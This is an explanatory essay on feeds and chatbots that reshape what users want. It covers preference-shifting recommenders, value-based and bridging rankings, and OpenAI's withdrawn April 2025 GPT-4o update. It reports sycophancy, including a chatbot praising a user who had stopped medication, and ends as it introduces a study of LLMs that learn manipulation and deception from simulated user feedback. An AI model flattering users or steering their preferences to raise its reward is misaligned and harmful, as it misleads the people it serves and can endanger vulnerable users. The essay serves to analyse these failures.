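A feed that changes what people want can be judged by at least two sets of preferences, the ones they had before and the ones they have after. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him brings a total of −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over three or more steps, the system therefore scores higher by converting him. The paper argues that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly add up preferences this way, because a click records what a person wants at that moment.

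Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but the same rule can trap someone who is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins. The system would keep him one, and pull him back if he began to doubt. The rule can also lead people into lives they hate, as in an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

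Final preferences are worse still as a standard, because none of Bob's earlier objections would count. The paper compares eight possible rules and finds a weakness in each:

| Judge recommendations by… | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people in |
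| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up improvements the system could bring |
| Preferences at the time, with no influence allowed | May leave the system little to do |
| Preferences at the time, one step ahead only | Can still reward harmful influence |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All the preferences a person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than with no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

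The one-step rule prevents some kinds of harmful influence but not others. A myopic system would leave Bob alone, but it would keep serving clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system with a longer horizon can account for that loss, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to tell from a problem's formal structure which preferences should count. If the conspiracy theories were jazz, and Bob were a listener who found the first album unbearable and loved every later one, the ratings would still be −100 and then +100, but many people would now want the system to continue. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

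### Preferences about how to change

The difference between the jazz listener and Bob may be that she wants to change. Ashton and Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender has to learn such wishes. These meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a service that gradually won him over with recipes would help him.

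The random-feed baseline would miss this, because if random recipes left his tastes unchanged, his new love of mushrooms would count as a deviation. People may also care how a change comes about. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by exploring but object to a company instilling it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. To give such a warning, a platform would have to predict the change, which the 2022 method has done only for simulated users. Their other suggestion, which is much easier to adopt, is that a platform tell people what it thinks they like, such as 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. Ana could then reject "quarrels" before a few clicks led the platform to show her quarrels for a year.

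A system that obeyed meta-preferences could still manipulate people by changing their meta-preferences first. Once converted, Bob might well approve of his conversion, just as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his addiction. The problem of choosing between earlier and later preferences then recurs with meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, so the problem should arise less often, but they don't know how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. For a feed, it seems safer to ask people before a change than after it, since their earlier answer cannot be a product of that change. They would also need to be able to revise that answer, or the system would lock them into it.

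### Evidence from deployed systems

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published demonstration that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users' preferences because doing so increases its reward. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since only the companies have the training records and user histories needed to check. Some of the conditions for it do exist. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning in its systems, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) report that such work at YouTube and Meta has significantly improved performance.

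*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a large randomised experiment on a live platform. A temporary campaign meant to promote a social good changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from that behaviour and shifted their feeds from some categories of content to others, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. But people designed the campaign, and the recommender adapted to its effects. The campaign may also have revealed tastes that users already had.

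The experiment in which X's ranked feed moved some users' opinions to the right also shows only that a feed can change people, not that the algorithm's training rewarded the change.

If recommenders were making people more predictable, one might expect each person's choices to narrow. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that findings on this often conflict. In some studies, recommendations led individuals to explore more, even as overall demand became concentrated on fewer items. In others, people's choices narrowed, and music listeners' habits became less diverse over time. Even consistent narrowing would not show that recommenders were making people more predictable, because a system that got better at finding what people already liked could also produce it.

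A company could look for tampering more directly by combining two of the methods above. It would build a model of its users from their histories, as Carroll and colleagues did, and train its recommender on that model. It would then train a second copy of the recommender on a version of the model in which preferences never change. If the two copies consistently recommended different posts to the same people, and the differences were larger than those between repeated training runs, the company would know which recommendations to investigate. The result would be only as reliable as the model of the users, but the company wouldn't have to experiment on anyone.

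## Feeds built on what users say they value

Tests for manipulation don't show what a recommender should optimise for instead of engagement. One obvious option is what users say they want. Platforms such as YouTube already include some of this in their rankings by predicting how users would answer surveys. But these surveys ask about single posts, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* points out that nobody can rate everything they see and that ratings of a few posts are hard to generalise.

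### Nineteen sliders

With a language model, a platform can ask people about their general values and apply the answers to every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a system that does this for X. GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of the 19 values on Schwartz's scale. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The system then multiplies each weight w by the matching value score v and adds up the results:

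score = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + … + w₁₉ · v₁₉

Posts with equal scores stay in the order X gave them. GPT-4o's scores are good enough for this purpose. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, its scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 points between one person's labels and the others'.

Suppose Ana sets caring to 1, connection to nature to 0.5 and novelty to −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero. With invented value scores, three posts would rank like this:

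| Post | Caring | Nature | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's new garden | 2 | 6 | 1 | **4.5** |
| Rent rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Airport quarrel | 0 | 0 | 5 | **−2.5** |

The quarrel drops to the bottom, as Ana would want. But the rent rules, which she needs to know about, would rank below any post that expresses a little kindness, because a plain explanation expresses hardly any values and usefulness isn't one of the listed values. Similarly, when people in the study set their own weights, the new feeds expressed values of every kind more strongly, because the method favours posts that express any values at all.

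The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two lists of 20 posts from their own For you feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which list reflected that value more. They were right 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely by value. It was about 90% for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting people.

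In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, some up to five, and some all 19. Those who moved one slider picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more did so 61.5% of the time. If everyone who couldn't tell the difference guessed, people truly recognised their feeds in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. The drop came mostly between one slider and two, and further sliders made little difference. Describing their values more fully may therefore make it harder for people to see whether the system has followed them.

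Being able to recognise a feed is also only weak evidence of wanting to use it. Each person took part in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen the new feed over X's for a month. *Understanding the Gap* provides a little evidence on satisfaction. Its 20 young adult participants put together a news feed for an imaginary person and found it more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. But they were judging their own work, and the study interviewed only people whose stated and revealed preferences already differed.

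### Rewarding approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking starts from a goal for society and promotes posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose one post pleases 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, and another pleases 50% of each. The first has the higher average approval, 55% against 50%. A simple bridging formula would count only the approval of the less pleased side, so the second post would rank higher, 50% to 20%. Real versions are more elaborate. A team at CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, designed one that uses the emotions in people's responses and the political diversity of the responders.

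*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several such ideas on live feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the American presidential election, a browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. The table shows how each alternative changed political polarisation, measured by people's feelings about the two parties and their comfort with having friends on the other side.

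| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging up, toxic down | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones in which, for example, liberals take conservative views | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Swapped political posts for ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
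| Added news | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, far less than the usual benchmark for a small effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not measurably change. The overall result on polarisation could be due to chance, because it passed only the usual 5% significance threshold and the researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes.

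*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an earlier experiment that re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week before the same election. The researchers moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up the feed for some users and down for others. People who saw more of these posts felt colder towards the other party. Seeing fewer reduced polarisation by about 2 points on the 100-point scale. This is close to the result of the longer test, which makes it less likely that the longer test's result was a fluke.

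Changing the ranking did not always reduce engagement. In the six-month test, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize the time people spent there, and the company might lose nothing by switching to a better feed. Of the five new rankings, only diverse approval, the purest form of bridging among them, reduced time on X.

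Hiding toxic posts more clearly reduced engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers, 742 people took part. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from them spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. The two experiments' results may differ because hiding posts leaves people with less to read, whereas most of the prosocial rankings reordered or replaced posts.

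People may have engaged less without missing the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxicity arouses curiosity, and that engagement and welfare don't necessarily go together. Someone may open an ugly argument just to see what it is about. If so, a successful fix would lower engagement and could look like a failure by that metric. Facebook faced the same problem when it judged changes to its 2018 formula by the metric they were meant to correct.

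Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the prosocial rankings, by 0.038 SD on average. Most of the decline came from the groups whose feeds added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers suspect that the news was upsetting, or that the new posts displaced ones people cared about. Added news reduced polarisation most, but it also worsened people's experience most. A platform that adopted it would be putting a social goal ahead of what users want, which may be defensible but is not the same as serving their stated preferences. Raising bridging posts while lowering toxic ones looks like the better compromise, since it reduced polarisation without measurably worsening people's experience.

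Both re-ranking experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve. The longer experiment's extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. More importantly, politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers. If Facebook's 2018 formula did push parties towards attacks, a formula that rewarded approval from both sides might reverse that.

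### Predicting who will return

Companies have mostly kept measuring behaviour instead, but over a longer period. Retention seems a better proxy for what users value than clicks, since people may click on a quarrel and regret it but are less likely to keep returning to a service they regret using. However, it is still difficult to trace a user's return to particular posts.

Pinterest, where people collect pictures of things like recipes and kitchens, looks for early signs that people will return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving pictures and following one picture to related ones predicted this change. Skimming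 many subjects was associated with a lower chance of it once the engineers adjusted for how many pictures people had seen, though the association was positive before that adjustment.

Pinterest now gives each picture credit for what the user does after opening it:

R = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r is the value of each later action and γ is a number up to 1 that gives less credit to actions further away. Suppose Ana opens a photo of a kitchen, then saves the next picture, only looks at the second, and downloads the third. If saving and downloading are each worth 1 and γ is 0.8, the kitchen photo earns 1 + 0 + 0.64 = 1.64. The ranker learns to predict these rewards and adds those predictions to its usual predictions of immediate responses. In a live test of rewards for downloads and screenshots, visits that included a meaningful action rose by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users rose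 by about 0.1%.

A second change shows why such tests need to run for a long time. Pinterest began penalising pictures that people opened and abandoned within a second. Average results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period return visits by less active users began to trend downward. Pinterest found that a limit of half a second suited these users better. After it changed the limit, the trend in return visits improved for both more and less active users, and people hid and reported fewer posts.

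### Satisfaction or habit

Measuring retention helped Pinterest catch a change that was driving people away. It is much less useful for people who keep coming back to a service they wish didn't exist, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Wang and colleagues call a chain of related pictures a "rabbit hole" and reward the ranker for starting productive ones. They judge success by visits, time spent and active users. As evidence, they report that deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions with quicker returns. People whose sessions lasted over five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than others, but both satisfied users and people with a strong habit would do that.

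Even a company that cared only about return visits might sometimes do well to send people away. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Viewing uses up a person's interest, as predators use up prey, and rest restores it. If the app answers a share p of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, the equations settle at:

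interest = a / (1 − p)

requests = N · (1 − interest) / (1 − p)

The constant a is her level of interest with no breaks, and N reflects how quickly interest recovers compared with how quickly viewing uses it up. With invented values of a = 0.25 and N = 10 requests a day, she asks for a video 7.5 times a day without breaks and gets one each time. If the app suggests a break half the time, her interest doubles to 0.5 and she asks 10 times a day, but watches only five videos. Her engagement, measured in requests, has risen by a third while her viewing has fallen by a third. In this model, breaks raise engagement only when content is engaging enough to exhaust people, which means a is below 0.5. The model assumes that she takes every break, and the method was tested on partly simulated data.

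The model also shows why a rise in visits is hard to interpret, since her interest may have recovered or the app may have become harder to resist. A platform could learn more by offering a random sample of users a time limit they can't dismiss with a tap. If a new ranking raised both retention and the share of people who chose the limit, habit would probably explain some of the extra visits. If retention rose and fewer people chose the limit, satisfaction would be the better explanation.

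### The case from Netflix

Netflix provides some of the best evidence that ordinary recommendations are worth having, though it comes from researchers who worked for the company. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to two million American users, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. They used it to predict how engagement would change with simpler recommenders:

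- It would fall by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier.
- It would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended whatever was most popular.
- It would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random.

In the model, much more of the effect comes from matching titles to the right people than from putting them on the screen. Most viewers probably wouldn't prefer a random selection. But offering one more episode to someone who can't resist it would also count as good matching. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users, because higher engagement can have different causes with different implications for welfare.

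*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 8.5 million subscribers. It compared those who received every improvement to the recommender over 60 days in early 2025 with others whose recommender stayed frozen. Subscribers with the improvements watched for 0.37% more hours and tried 1.2% more titles, and some viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. They also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.

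However, the share of titles that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommender led people to start extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices, and found that the average match was otherwise about as good as before. Someone who watches two mediocre films in a month on top of ten good ones may still be better off, depending on what they would otherwise have done with those evenings. Netflix doesn't observe that alternative, which is the outside option W in the two-selves model.

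Defenders of Netflix also argue that a service funded only by subscriptions earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing. It earns money when people decide the service is worth its price, so, these defenders argue, it can conflict with what its customers want only if customers pay for things they don't want.

Subscriptions remove one reason to keep people watching until two in the morning, but a renewal shows only that a user thinks the whole service is worth its price. Suppose Ana would get $30 a month of value from a service that stopped after each episode, and $20 from one whose autoplay keeps her up late. If both charge $15, she pays either way, and the company can't tell from her payment that a third of the value is gone. She would leave only if the value fell below $15 or a competitor offered her the better version. In the two-selves model, a free platform could make a user's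 experience worse until it was worth nothing to her. A subscription service could make it worse only until it was worth the price.

Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs as proxies for long-term retention, according to Aridor and colleagues, so it doesn't learn mainly from renewals. A subscriber who watches later into the night than she planned therefore produces the same positive signals as she would on a free platform. In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Guo, Tong and colleagues at Netflix warn that optimising for immediate interactions can hurt retention, and that a good title can look weak because a model placed it badly.

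### Controls, echo chambers and new proxies

A feed built on stated values depends on users making the effort to state them. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon observe that Facebook already let users rank particular friends' posts higher, but almost nobody did because managing such settings took too much effort. The slider experiments don't show whether people would make that effort unpaid, because the researchers paid them to take part. Some participants who could move all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others who had fewer sliders wanted more. Answering a few questions when they join, with an easy way to change the answers, would take users less effort. People will also use a control when it solves a problem they feel, as most participants in the phone experiment did by setting limits on their own use.

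Users who choose the values in their feeds could also shut out people they disagree with. The simulated Twitter feed built from stated preferences showed readers fewer posts from their political opponents. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far any user can raise or lower a value compared with the rest of the population, or mixing in posts that express other values but win broad approval. Either would reduce the risk, but users might reasonably ask why their settings count only up to a point, and the platform would have to decide how much unwanted material each person should see.

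People can also game any new measure. If a ranker rewards compassion, a creator can open an attack with two sentences of sympathy and see whether the language model rates it as compassionate. The live tests couldn't reveal this because creators didn't know about them and had nothing to gain. Vendrov and Nixon add that a company able to reduce anger in a feed can also increase it, and that a system designed to suppress anger may bury justified anger about a botched disaster response. Combining several signals and checking them against fresh surveys would make gaming harder, but the checks would have to continue for as long as the ranking was in use.

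A recommender can undo a correction even if nobody games it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign to get people to sleep. Between one and five in the morning, a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users who received the promotion, and their total use of the platform rose by 2.18%. The researchers think the platform had been showing some of these users too few celebrity videos, and that the recommender learned this from their response to the reminders.

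## ChatGPT: the April 2025 update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

A chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' approval changes what those replies contain, whereas a feed can only choose among things that other people have made. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the users who tried it had liked it. The company withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

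There are two main accounts of the decision. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trained and tested the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts largely agree, but OpenAI's is vaguer about the warnings and doesn't mention that the update brought people back more often.

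### How several signals become one score

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, follows OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and is liked by users.

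OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, like the one that ranks a feed:

reward = w₁ · main signal + w₂ · user approval

One user mockingly asked the April version whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Suppose Ana asks the same question in earnest, and the model tries out a candid reply and a flattering one. With invented ratings, the rewards depend on the weights like this:

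| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Reward, weights 1 and 0 | Reward, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.80** | **0.71** | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.62 | **0.70** |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once user approval carries more than about 43% of the weight. The main signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin as before, but it counts for less. OpenAI describes a similar effect in the April update, which added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the primary signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

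The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid reply's reward is 0.09 higher than the flattering reply's. If two further changes each raised the flattering reply's reward by 0.05, neither alone would put it ahead, but together they would.

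Adding the thumbs signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ana can tell at once if a reply is rude or ignores her question, but she presses the button long before the café fails and can't foresee that it will. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI was already relying on users' preferences before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that a shift towards user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and significantly raised the number of daily users. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o heavily trained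 this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued because the model was popular.

A faulty system message, the set of standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI later wrote that such instructions affect replies less than training does, and it still withdrew the model after changing them.

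### The evidence before the launch

Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests the standout was one that staff called HH. This is the evidence OpenAI had when it decided whether to release it:

| Evidence | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | OpenAI |
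| A/B tests, users' opinions | Users seemed to like it | OpenAI |
| A/B tests, daily return | Users were more likely to come back each day | Four employees, to the Times |
| Expert testers | Some thought it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI |
| Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone | Too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users | A member of the team, to the Times |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed | OpenAI |

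The two accounts differ most on the testers' warning. According to OpenAI's report, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers noticed sycophancy even though it wasn't on their official list. In that case, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its report suggests.

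OpenAI describes a choice between positive test results and the "subjective flags" of a few experts, and says it launched the update because users had responded well. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so the experts had no figure to compare with the A/B results. Such a test was possible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but HH's flattery put ordinary users at risk.

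In early 2023, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used it, which he says was controversial among researchers who cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

The favourable figures were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because the A/B test was not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained HH partly on what users liked, then asked other users whether they liked it. If people reward flattery, this training makes the model flatter them more, and the test then scores it higher. The hands-on checks were the only ones in which someone asked whether users ought to like the replies. The developer Simon Willison said OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule these checks.

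### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Georgetown Law cites a more serious case, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system message, and on Monday the 28th it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

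Most users may have gone on liking HH, as the A/B tests suggested, despite the complaints. Those came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and OpenAI has published no figures from the tests or from the days after the launch. Testers may have reacted differently because each saw only their own conversations, while people on social media could see that the chatbot was praising everyone. OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had improved the company's daily figures. Facebook's chief executive, by contrast, had declined repairs that would noticeably lower his company's main metric.

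But the rollback reversed only the latest update and left the sycophancy that an earlier one had introduced. OpenAI restored a version released in late March, known to staff as GG, and described it as more balanced. Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

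### The harms people allege

HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain most of the harm attributed to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. Many used it for hours a day over weeks or months, when GG or another version was the default. The investigation had no comparison group, and some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

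The lawsuits mostly concern the design of the product as a whole. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Raine, a California teenager, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide from March until he died in April. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits* (Ortutay, 2025), these suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

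Plaintiffs have continued to file suits in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports one by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and a court would have to decide what caused the harm in each case.

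An A/B test based on averages could easily miss such cases even if the model did cause them. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Suppose 100,000 people are given a new version in a test, and the new version raises the number with such signs from 70 to 105. Anyone counting those signs could notice the increase, but the average rating would hardly change even if all 35 additional people pressed thumbs-down, and some might press thumbs-up. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

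### A less flattering model and a target for growth

OpenAI promised in its May report to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Georgetown Law noted in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them.

When training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score on fixed prompts fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. This is the clearest evidence that a company can reduce sycophancy when it explicitly tries to. OpenAI doesn't say whether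 the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, as HH had learned to satisfy users.

Outside researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, also found an improvement. They judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

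Many users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and some felt they had lost a friend. According to Platformer, the launch and the sudden removal of GPT-4o caused the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, and the company restored access to the old model within about a week. These users asked for GPT-4o and used it, so their stated and revealed preferences agreed. Some had good reasons, such as creative work that GPT-4o did better. Others may have wanted it back because months of validation had made them dependent on it. Neither their requests nor their usage would distinguish the two groups.

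OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, states that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that a shorter visit often means ChatGPT worked. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find the product useful. HH, the April update, had done well on daily return, so that measure alone would not have prevented its release.

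In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote to all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, or by making it more flattering.

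In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of such signals and could now benefit from the engagement they brought. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, reports that Altman also wanted to top LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two replies. Competing for those votes gives a company much the same incentive as training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

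### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When it announced this, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though fewer people will use a model they have to select than the default. It also said that those users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that users were again protesting, partly because they found the newer model cold.

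Use of ChatGPT kept growing. Altman told staff in February that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for. The wider range suggests that growing usefulness explains at least some of the increase, since flattery alone would give people little reason to try new tasks.

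OpenAI has published less about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the default models it introduced in August, has no section on it. The closest measure is a set of deliberately difficult simulated conversations that test how the model handles emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, broke OpenAI's rules in 3.9% of replies on emotional reliance, up from 1.1% for the previous default, and in 9.9% of replies on self-harm, up from 3.3%. OpenAI considered only the increase on self-harm statistically significant. It saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, released it, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

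That decision is a fair test of OpenAI's promise to block launches even when tests on users look good. OpenAI had better evidence than in April 2025, because it counted bad replies instead of relying on whether people liked the model. But bad replies about self-harm are rare in ordinary use and may appear only late in a long conversation, so a trial on live users could miss an increase that the simulations were designed to find.

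## Language models trained in experiments to win approval, sales and votes

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers can isolate the effect of one reward by training a small model on it and comparing the model's behavior before and after. In most of these experiments, other language models simulate the users. This costs little and puts nobody at risk, but real people may react differently.

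### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, each played by another language model.
2. The model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
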